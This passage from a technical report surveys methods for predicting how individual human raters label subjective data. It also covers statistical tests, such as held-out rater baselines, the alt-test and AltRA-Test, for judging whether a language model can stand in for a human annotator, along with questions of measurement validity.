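Teams could predict the distribution for each item, each rater's own answer, or both. Earlier editions had scored distributions with cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because a 2024 study found that it behaved counterintuitively. For sarcasm and paraphrases, they used earth mover's distance and the average absolute error divided by the range of the scale. For irony and sentence pairs, they used Manhattan distance and the error rate.

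Opt-ICL, described by Sorensen and Choi (2025) in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, was the overall winner on both targets. They started with Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, and trained it on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary. They then trained it on each competition dataset, using prompts that each contained a single rater's answers. To predict a new answer, they fitted as many of that rater's past answers as they could into the prompt, from about 16 for irony to 35 for paraphrases, and used the model's probability for each option. On ordered scales they submitted the median of the predicted distribution, because the median minimises the expected absolute error. To predict an item's distribution, they averaged the probabilities for the people who had rated it.

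DeMeVa (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) came second. It gave GPT-4o ten of a rater's past answers, without training it further, and tallied the predicted answers into a distribution. The third-placed system (Nguyen and Dang, *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*) was a much smaller BERT model trained on pairs of texts and raters.

The table gives each system's score for distributions, then its score for individual raters. Lower scores are better. BoN Appetite combined several answers from a language model. The "most frequent" baseline gives every item the most common answer or distribution in the training data.

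| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrases | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 / 0.156 | 0.422 / 0.289 | 1.200 / 0.119 | 0.449 / 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 / 0.172 | 0.469 / 0.300 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.382 / 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.835 / 0.228 | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 0.233 / 0.124 |
| BoN Appetite | 0.928 / 0.231 | 0.466 / 0.414 | 1.797 / 0.228 | 0.356 / 0.272 |
| Most frequent | 1.170 / 0.239 | 0.518 / 0.316 | 3.231 / 0.362 | 0.595 / 0.345 |
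| Random | 1.543 / 0.352 | 0.687 / 0.499 | 3.350 / 0.367 | 0.676 / 0.497 |

The leading systems easily beat the baselines on paraphrases, where four raters had each given hundreds of answers, often with explanations. On irony, which was much harder, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that predicted the most common answer for everyone. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, since people don't always repeat their own labels.

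Opt-ICL's accuracy depended most on raters' past answers. When Sorensen and Choi included only one of a rater's past answers in the prompt, the error for individual raters rose from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrases. Removing demographics made little difference. Lowmanstone and colleagues, however, found no significant link between how many ratings a person had given and how well models predicted that person's ratings. Sorensen and Choi's test is more direct because they removed answers from the same people, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people.

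The three leading systems all predicted individual raters' judgements first and derived the distributions from those predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding raters' behaviour improves predictions overall, but it does not seem necessary for predicting distributions. PromotionGo, which had no information about raters, scored 0.428 on the distributions for irony, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL's 0.422. Opt-ICL also had the advantage of being given the identities of the people who rated each test item.

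The organisers concluded that prompting large models with raters' past answers generalised best, that smaller trained models were competitive when there were few raters, and that raters' explanations helped. They think the best way to score ordered ratings is still unsettled.

### When the ranking depends on the metric

On irony, BoN Appetite tied with DeMeVa for sixth place at predicting distributions but came ninth at predicting individual answers, where DeMeVa tied for second. Compared with the most-frequent baseline, BoN Appetite did better on distributions (0.466 to 0.518, where lower is better) and much worse on individual answers (0.414 to 0.316). A developer who saw only one of these scores could easily misjudge the system.

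Rankings can also change between metrics that score methods against the same target. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compared five ways of representing raters in the same model. On sarcasm, one method had the lowest absolute error, another the highest F1 and a third the highest ROC AUC, but the differences were small and may be partly noise. On irony, the method that did best by all three measures on the development data had the highest error rate of the five on the competition's test data.

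*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 ratings each. Kohli trained some models on majority labels and others on smoothed labels, which move a fixed share of the probability away from the majority label on every item. With 20% smoothing, average KL divergence fell from 0.226 to 0.175. But the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed at about 0.48, because smoothing adds the same uncertainty to clear items as to divisive ones. Training on the real soft labels lowered the divergence to 0.136 and raised the correlation to 0.643.

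### Separating raters from users

Every rater in the LeWiDi test data also appeared in the training data, but a deployed system would often have to predict the judgements of people who were not in its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing this, therefore separates the raters who supply training data from the users whose judgements the model must predict. It also tests what happens when the model gets a few of a user's ratings, either during training or later in the prompt.

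The training data normally excludes the test texts. In an "extended" version, the model can learn from other people's ratings of those texts. The table gives F1 scores (higher is better) for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model on two of the five datasets.

| What the model knows about the user | Chatbot safety, new texts | Chatbot safety, extended | Irony, new texts | Irony, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
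| Nothing | 0.340 | 0.440 | 0.555 | 0.579 |
| Demographics | 0.400 | 0.453 | 0.542 | 0.575 |
| Demographics and a few ratings | 0.420 | 0.457 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Identifier and a few ratings | 0.434 | 0.456 | 0.534 | 0.586 |

On safety, other people's ratings of the same texts improved the model by about as much as the most useful information about the user, though the extended version also has more training data, which may explain part of the gain. On irony with new texts, nothing the model learned about users helped. A test that shares texts or raters with the training data can therefore make a model look better at predicting new people than it is.

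Lo and colleagues calculate F1 over all ratings. They also calculate it separately for each user, each text and each demographic group, and average the scores in each case. Averaging by user stops the people who gave the most ratings from dominating the result. The average across demographic groups can still hide a low score for one group, so a developer who wants a worst-group score would need the lowest group F1.

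### How many raters an item needs

A soft label based on five ratings is only an estimate. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic and a model predicts 30%. Five raters can't produce a share of 30%, so even this perfect prediction gets a Manhattan distance above zero.

| Raters per item | Average Manhattan distance of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
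| 20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 |

The irony dataset has about five ratings per item, and the best system's distance was 0.422. The lowest achievable distance on this dataset is probably below 0.35, since raters agree more on some items, but it is unlikely to be close to 0. Part of the apparent model error is therefore sampling noise.

With few raters, a wrong prediction can score better on Manhattan distance than the true share. In the example with five raters, predicting 20% gives an average distance of 0.33, slightly better than the 0.35 for predicting the true share. Cross-entropy and squared error don't have this flaw, because on average both are lowest at the true share, so replacing cross-entropy introduced it. The flaw may help explain why Sorensen and Choi got their best development scores on two datasets by blending each rater's predicted probabilities with a single predicted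 answer, which makes the distribution more concentrated.

The number of ratings needed depends on what the developer wants to measure. Kohli trained models on soft labels built from random subsets of the available raters, then calculated how much of the improvement over majority labels each subset captured. The safety figures use the larger part of DICES, with 58 raters as the full set.

| Raters per item | Sentence pairs, KL divergence | Sentence pairs, ranking by disagreement | Safety, KL divergence | Safety, ranking by disagreement |
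|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten raters were enough to match the distribution of answers well, but identifying the most divisive items took 20 to 50. Kohli argues that this is because KL divergence depends mainly on the most popular answer's share, which a few raters can estimate, while measuring disagreement also requires the shares of the less popular answers. A real project may need more raters than these figures suggest, because Kohli used all 100 ratings per sentence pair to decide when to stop training.

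Other work gives similar or higher numbers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation improved little beyond 20 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters for reliable statistical tests from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. A strict rater affects every item they judge, so their ratings provide less evidence than the same number of ratings from different people.

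Few projects can afford 20 ratings for every item, and the models that Zhang and Çöltekin tested often underestimated how much raters would disagree on the most divisive items. A team could instead collect three ratings for each item and add more only where they differ, but it would miss many contested items. If 30% of people would call a comment toxic, three randomly chosen raters would all agree 37% of the time.

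## Tests of whether a model can replace a human rater

Suppose six people rate a set of comments, and a language model's ratings have a correlation of 0.65 with the averages of theirs. To judge whether the model could do a rater's job, we need to know what correlation a seventh person would get, because a person wouldn't match the averages perfectly either. The model is doing well if that person would get 0.5, but badly if they would get 0.9.

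### Why averaging flatters the model

Researchers often compare the model's score with the agreement between individual raters, which is unfair to the human raters. Suppose each rating is the sum of a value that all raters share and random noise, with equal variance, and that the noise is independent across raters.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | 0.50 |
| One person with the average of the other five | 0.65 |
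| A model exactly as noisy as one person, with the average of all six | 0.65 |

Averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual ratings, so an average is easier to predict than a single rating. Comparing the last row with the first therefore makes the model look better than people, although it is exactly as good as a single person. Even a model whose noise had 2.4 times the variance of a person's would score 0.50 against the averages and appear to match human performance.

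*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in software engineering, where researchers use language models to judge code and the text that programmers write about it. The paper calls the unfair comparison the "raw gap".

### The held-out rater baseline

The remedy is to give people the same easy target. He and colleagues hold out one rater, take the median of the others' ratings, and measure how well the held-out person matches it. They do this for every rater. If hᵢⱼ is rater j's rating of item i, and mᵢ,₋ⱼ is the median of everyone else's ratings of that item, the baseline is

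α_ref = α of the pairs (mᵢ,₋ⱼ, hᵢⱼ), for every item i and rater j

where α is Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales. Comment 3 from the invented table at the start of this report, with ratings of 0, 2, 0, 3 and 4, supplies five pairs.

| Held-out rater | Own rating | Median of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 1 |

The model's score, α_model, is its agreement with the median rating across all raters, which is 2 for this comment. The matched gap is α_ref − α_model. A positive gap means a typical person does better than the model.

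The comparison is still slightly uneven, because the model's target includes one more rater than each person's. It also works poorly with small panels. With three raters, the held-out person is compared with the median of only two ratings, which is noisy, so He and colleagues recommend at least four raters.

### Results on three software-engineering datasets

He and colleagues reanalysed three existing datasets.

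| What people rated | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 3–12% |
| Commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change | 400 | 6 | 0 to 4 | 45–50% |
| Readability of Java code | 124 | 9 | 1 to 5 | 7% |

The contested shares are not directly comparable because the definition of "contested" varied. A summary was contested if all three raters gave different scores. A commit message was contested if any two of its six raters were at least 2 points apart, which is more likely with more raters. For readability, an item was contested if fewer than three of the nine raters matched the median. Partial agreement was also common, and items with partial agreement and contested items together made up more than a third of the items on every criterion.

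For each dataset, He and colleagues took the model that the original study had found best: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They then ran three newer models. The table gives alpha over all items.

| Criterion | Between people | Held-out baseline | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary covers the content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
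| Summary covers the content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Summary is concise (Java) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary is concise (Python) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary is fluent (Java) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Summary is fluent (Python) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
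| Message says why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code is readable | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges were below the held-out baseline on all nine criteria, although the last two differences were not statistically significant. In the raw comparison, the model would have been ahead of people only on those two criteria (0.75 against 0.69, and 0.28 against 0.23).

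The newer models were significantly below the baseline on every criterion, and none beat the original judge on more than four. These results may understate what models can do, because He et al. reused prompts that the earlier studies had chosen with older models, and stronger models are now available. Alpha also counts a model as disagreeing with people if it ranks summaries in the same order but scores each one a point lower. A few example ratings in the prompt might correct this offset.

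Two methods that combine several judgements from GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, better than the baseline of 0.40, but showed no consistent advantage on the other two datasets.

### Why contested items mislead

Averages over all items can hide a model's poor performance on contested ones, so it seems sensible to report results on contested items separately, as Elangovan and colleagues recommended in 2025. But choosing items because people disagreed about them creates a second bias.

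Suppose two people label comments as toxic or not toxic, and a researcher keeps only the comments on which they differ. Their agreement on these comments is 0%. A third person must agree with exactly one of them on each comment, so that person's agreement with the two averages 50%. The third person, or a model in the same position, appears to match people far better than they match each other, but only because the researcher did not use the third set of labels to select the comments.

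GPT-4-turbo seemed to do very well on the contested code summaries. Its alpha for content coverage was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the held-out baseline was close to 0 in both. He and colleagues then held out one of the three human raters, used the other two to decide which summaries were contested, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the model.

| Judge | Lead over the baseline, Java | Lead over the baseline, Python |
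|---|---|---|
| A held-out person | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, scored in the same way | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary rater therefore showed a larger "superhuman" lead than the model did.

Because the commit messages had six raters, He and colleagues could run another check. They used three raters to choose the contested messages and the other three to supply both the model's target and the human baseline, then averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the first three. On contested messages, GPT-4's apparent lead at judging whether a message explains why the change was made was 0.24 in the raw comparison and 0.06 against the held-out baseline. With separate raters it was 0.03, close to zero.

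These checks show that the apparent lead is weak evidence that models are good at judging contested items, not that models are bad at it. He et al. advise keeping human review for such items.

The same bias works against the model on items where everyone agreed. If a researcher selects items with unanimous ratings, the human baseline is 1 by definition, and the model can at best match it. When He and colleagues selected high-agreement commit messages using only the other raters' ratings, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and to 0.76 for "why". On readability ratings, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement items fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

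He and colleagues call the procedure Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation. It groups items by agreement, compares the model with a held-out person in each group, and checks how much of any difference comes from the grouping.

### One score for the whole dataset

For studies that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), on which 0 means no better than random scoring and 1 means as close to people's ratings as people are to one another. For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the model's average distance from them, and R the average distance of a random scorer who uses each score as often as people do. Then

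HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C), where w = max(0, R − C)

The weight w is large when people agree much more than they would by chance. He and colleagues give an example with three items rated from 1 to 5, where people use all five scores equally often.

| Ratings | C | R | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

A model that gives the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60, whatever it gives the third. The score therefore suits tasks in which disagreement is mostly noise. It is a poor choice if the developer wants to model disagreement, because an item that splits raters into opposite camps does not affect the score.

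### The alternative annotator test

A baseline shows how far a model is from human performance but not whether it is close enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test, which they shorten to alt-test, works as follows:

1. **Hold out a rater.** Call this person j.
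2. **Compare two matches.** For each item that j rated, calculate how closely the model's rating matches those of the remaining raters, and how closely j's does. For labels, the measure is the share of raters who gave the same label. For scores, it is the root mean squared difference.
3. **Count the wins.** Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model is at least as close as j, and ρ_person the share on which j is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
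4. **Test the difference.** Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is a margin that reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. **Repeat for every rater.** Correct the results for the number of tests.
6. **Decide.** The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, who are more expensive. With an ε of 0.2, no ties and enough items, a model can beat an expert even if the expert is closer to the other raters on 55% of items and the model on only 45%. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as a person.

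The choice of margin strongly affects whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins on ten datasets with four models. With margins below 0.05, almost every model failed on almost every dataset, and with margins above 0.3, almost every model passed. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

With the recommended margins and no examples in the prompt, at least one of six models passed on eight of the ten datasets. Other prompting methods raised this to nine. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, but the variation within tasks is still useful to know about. For images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on shape. On ratings of summaries, adding four examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average share of wins from 0 to 0.77, because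 the examples made it use the scale more as people do.

Ties can let a useless model pass. Raters gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency, so a program that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

Some users also read too much into a pass. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, applied the test to samples of 58 and 29 items and describes a model that passed as "statistically indistinguishable" from the human raters. The test cannot show this, because it only checks whether the model is worse than people by more than the margin. A slightly worse model can therefore pass, and so can one that is much more consistent than any person.

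### The ideal judge is an average

A model does better on the alt-test when its ratings are near the middle of the human ratings. Suppose a model gives comment 3 a 2. When Rater E is held out, the model's root mean squared distance from the other four raters is 1.5 and Rater E's is 3.0. The model also beats Raters A, C and D when each is held out, and ties with Rater B, who also gave a 2.

Calderon and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The best possible judge always gives the majority vote under their measure for labels and the mean under their measure for scores. This judge is at least as close as the held-out person on every item.

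The ideal replacement for a human rater under this test is therefore the pseudo-human that Gordon and colleagues criticised. That is reasonable if the team was going to average the ratings anyway. But if the team wants to preserve minority views, a perfect result could mean that the model has removed them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest changes for subjective tasks, such as giving more weight to raters from minority groups or to comments that only one rater flagged. The researcher must then choose the weights, much as a developer using jury learning chooses who sits on the jury.

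### AltRA-Test: no shared raters needed

The alt-test needs to know who gave each rating, and each rater must have judged a fair number of items. Many crowdsourced datasets don't meet these conditions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test that needs only several ratings per item:

1. **Resample the items.** Draw items at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set.
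2. **Draw human panels.** For each item, pick k of its human ratings at random. The experiments used three.
3. **Swap one rating.** Make a second version of each panel in which the model's rating replaces one of the k.
4. **Compare agreement.** Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).
5. **Allow a margin.** Calculate R_m − R_h + ε, where ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h).
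6. **Repeat and decide.** Do this several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above 0.

The constant c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement the researcher will accept, and Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. They set this value using panels of three, so k_c is 3. The factor k_c / k shrinks the margin for larger panels, because swapping one rating in ten changes agreement less than swapping one in three.

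With three ratings per panel, two of the three possible pairs include the model. If the model uses each label as often as people do, a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement therefore allows it to disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with each other.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data with known correct labels. With 200 items, models more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1%. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time.

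They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. Not every model could process every kind of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. Models passed in 71 pairs (35%) with a prompt that told them to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair. Results varied widely between datasets, as these from the step-by-step prompt show.

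| Task | Human agreement | Margin | Agreement after the swap | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.77–0.79 | 11 of 11 |
| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.27–0.50 | 0 of 11 |
| Persuasiveness of an argument | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.01–0.18 | 0 of 11 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.18–0.61 | 0 of 11 |

The best models for rating hate speech lowered agreement by only 0.03, which is within the margin. They still failed the test because 300 items were too few to rule out a drop larger than the margin.

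These results look better for models than those of He and colleagues, partly because AltRA-Test allows a margin. When GPT-4 judged whether commit messages explain why a change was made, its average alpha with individual raters was 0.65, against 0.69 between two raters. That is about 13% more disagreement, so GPT-4 was worse than a person but probably within AltRA-Test's margin. Differences between tasks also matter. When judging how well Java summaries covered the content, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with people more than twice as much as they disagreed with each other.

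### How much a pass is worth

A pass means little if the raters hardly agree. The margin grows with human disagreement, and a model can easily replace one of several people who answer almost at random. In the simulations, a model that chose labels at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below this level and account for 39 of the 201 pairs, so the overall pass rates include some results that their advice would exclude.

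Models also look better than they are when researchers choose the best prompt and report its result on the same items. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of students' answers, reports that for 90 of 103 scoring criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test. But only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations (42%) passed.

That is about 56 combinations per criterion. If 56 unsuitable combinations each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time. Real combinations resemble one another, so this probability is lower, and luck can't explain a pass rate of 42%. Still, a developer who picks the best of dozens of combinations should test it again on new items.

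The two replacement tests can also give different results. Omar and colleagues compared them on the nine datasets where both could run, and the results matched in 68 of 94 cases. The largest differences were on subjective tasks. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the alt-test passed none. On chatbot safety, AltRA-Test passed four and the alt-test passed nine. These datasets have no correct answers that could show which test was right.

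One dataset, of photographs of everyday objects and animals, has gold labels that allow a check of AltRA-Test. People identified the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least this accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for factual questions, but it doesn't show what a pass means for matters of opinion.

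### Passing overall but failing a group

A model can pass AltRA-Test while misjudging what a small group thinks, because the test draws its panels from all the raters. If one rater in ten belongs to a minority, 70% of three-person panels include no one from that minority, so disagreeing with it has little effect on the model's result.

Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups, each with its own correct answers. Models that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but when that group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely did, even if they reproduced the smaller group's views more reliably than its own members did. The test can therefore reject an accurate model of a minority and accept one that ignores the minority.

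The group-wise variant addresses this by running the whole test separately within each group, using only that group's ratings. Omar and colleagues applied it to the 350-conversation part of DICES, with all 123 raters, and defined 13 overlapping groups by age, gender, race and education. Four models had passed the test with panels drawn from all raters.

| Model | Groups passed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 13 |
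| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 13 |

Three of the four models failed with Latinx raters. This is only weak evidence that those models misjudge Latinx raters specifically, because all the failures were narrow and running 13 tests makes an occasional failure more likely even for a good model. The analysis also appears to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. Careless ratings lower human agreement, which makes the margin easier for a model to meet.

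Few datasets can support such a test, because each group needs at least three ratings per item on about 100 items. If five raters are randomly assigned to each comment and a group makes up 10% of raters, fewer than 1% of comments will have three or more ratings from that group. That would be about 920 comments in a dataset as large as the one Gordon and colleagues used, which had 107,620, but only about 13 in a dataset of 1,500. For a group that makes up 2% of raters, even the larger dataset would supply only about eight, so a developer would have to recruit members of the group specifically.

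Without group labels, a developer can use an equivalence variant of the test, which also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much. This variant needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, a model exactly as noisy as a person passed only 52% of the time.

### Applying the tests to juries and simulated groups

Replacement tests compare a model with the people who rated the items, but a developer may choose a jury because its make-up differs from that group's. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study, for example, chose far more non-White jurors than the dataset's average panel contained. A modelled jury that accurately reproduced those jurors' views might fail a test against the whole pool of raters.

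A fairer test would use real panels with the same make-up as the jury. The developer could recruit two such panels, measure how closely their average ratings match, and require the modelled jury to match a real panel as closely. Gordon and colleagues' test on panels of ten had no such baseline. If people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the earlier example, the mean ratings of two random panels of ten would differ by about 0.43 on average, whereas the modelled juries' error was 0.27. But the model was given which ten people it was predicting, so a stricter baseline would be to have the same ten people rate the comments again.

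A good model of one particular rater should disagree with the other raters as often as that rater does, so agreement with them is the wrong target. The natural human baseline is how often the rater gives the same answer when asked again. Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters' second answers matched their first 74% of the time for offensive language.

Even this baseline makes the model look better than it is. Under the flip-rate formula from the disagreement deconvolution, a 74% match implies that about 15% of labels are slips. A model that always predicted the person's usual label would match about 85% of their answers, because it makes no slips. A model that scores 74% may therefore appear to perform as well as a human but still have plenty of room to improve.

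The group-wise test is also limited evidence for simulated raters. Gemma passed in all 13 groups using the same label for every group in each conversation. This suggests that the groups' judgements were similar enough for one label to fit them all, but it doesn't show that Gemma can predict how the groups differ. To test a simulation, a developer would have to prompt the model separately for each group and check that its answers match that group better than its answers without a group prompt do. Profiles often failed this check in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. A single label also can't show how divided a group is, and Omar and colleagues leave a test of whole distributions to future work.

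None of these tests can detect a mistake that the model shares with the raters. If four of five raters miss the coded insult in comment 2, a model that also misses it will score better for agreeing with most of them, while a model that recognises the insult will lower the panel's agreement.

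## Whether a pseudo-human score measures what it is meant to

A model can predict its target accurately and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American health care, where providers used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs cost the most. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than White patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one such program selected were Black, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

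Ratings can be the wrong target in the same way. If the question is vague or the developer asks the wrong people, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will reproduce the flaw too. Social scientists call offensiveness a construct, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is how far a score measures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish it from accuracy on new data, the test computer scientists mostly rely on.

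### From a concept to a score

Suppose a model gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how offensive women over 60 would find it. To check the score, a developer first needs to say exactly what it is meant to measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences.

| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | "Offensive" could mean hurtful to the reader, insulting to others or too crude for a public forum |
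| Systematised concept: one explicit definition | The share of US women over 60 who would say that the comment offends them personally |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure that produces scores | The rating question, the raters, the model and the rule for combining its predictions |
| Measurements | A score of 0.40 for a particular comment |

Choosing the definition is partly a question of values, whereas building the instrument is a technical task. Wallach and colleagues want developers to debate the two separately, so that people without technical training, including members of the groups concerned, can help choose the definition. When developers don't write a definition down, they still choose one implicitly through the guidelines or the prompt. Jury learning makes one part of the definition explicit, who judges, but leaves open what "toxic" means, so two jurors may be answering different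 questions.

### Reliability

A reliable instrument gives a comment the same score each time the developer measures it. A trained network with fixed weights does this, but a language model's answers can vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that language models used as judges scored inconsistently across runs and, in the worst case, almost arbitrarily.

A developer can test a score's reliability by repeating the prompt, changing details that shouldn't matter and, for a trained model, retraining it from a different random start. If reversing the order of the answer options moves a comment's score from 0.40 to 0.55, a difference of 0.10 between two comments means little. Reliability alone is not enough, because a program that gives every comment 0.40 is perfectly reliable but can't distinguish one comment from another.

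Some changes are legitimate. If a word turns into an insult over several years, its score should rise.

### Evidence for validity

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence that a score measures what it is meant to. The simplest is face validity, which means that the scores look plausible. A model that rates a birthday greeting as more offensive than a slur fails this check, but passing it is only weak evidence that the scores are valid.

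A score has **content validity** if it covers everything in the definition and nothing else. Condescension and jokes about age can offend women over 60 as much as swearing does. If the training comments contain plenty of swearing but hardly any condescension, the model has little chance to learn how offensive condescension is to these women. The formula must also fit the definition. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 0 and a 4 have the same mean as two 2s, so a mean suits a definition based on average strength of feeling but not one based on the share of women who are offended. Evidence of content validity comes mainly from reviews by women over 60 and people who study language, who look for gaps in the definition, the question and the sample of comments. Most of the rater models described earlier used an existing dataset and its question, so they inherited any gaps.

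**Convergent validity** is agreement with an already validated measure of the same construct. In the example, this could be direct ratings from a new sample of women over 60. Most published evidence about rater models and simulated raters is of this kind, including tests of whether a model can replace a human rater. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe that early studies of language models as judges also relied mainly on this kind of evidence. They object that the human ratings used for comparison may not be valid themselves.

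One example is SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time, scored them from 1 to 5 and had a definition of fluency. Later researchers tested language models against these ratings but gave the models different instructions. One paper used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition. Another used scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 100. A third gave no definition and asked for either a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. A high correlation between human and model ratings is hard to interpret when the people and the model followed different instructions. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between two unvalidated measures can create a false sense of security, for example when two models learn from the same flawed ratings.

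A score can correlate well with the right ratings because it measures something closely related. Tests of **discriminant validity** check for this. Suppose the predicted scores for women over 60 and men under 30 correlate at 0.98 across comments, but real ratings from large samples of the two groups correlate at only 0.80. The model is then mostly measuring how offensive comments are in general. To test whether it is reacting to swearing, the developer could write pairs of comments that differ only in a swear word and check whether the predicted score for women over 60 changes as much as their real ratings do.

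This evidence is often missing or unfavourable. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that language models confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. When Amin and colleagues tested whether models could predict differences between gender groups, several did worse than people. A model given a demographic prompt may also stereotype, and its score then partly measures a common belief about the group.

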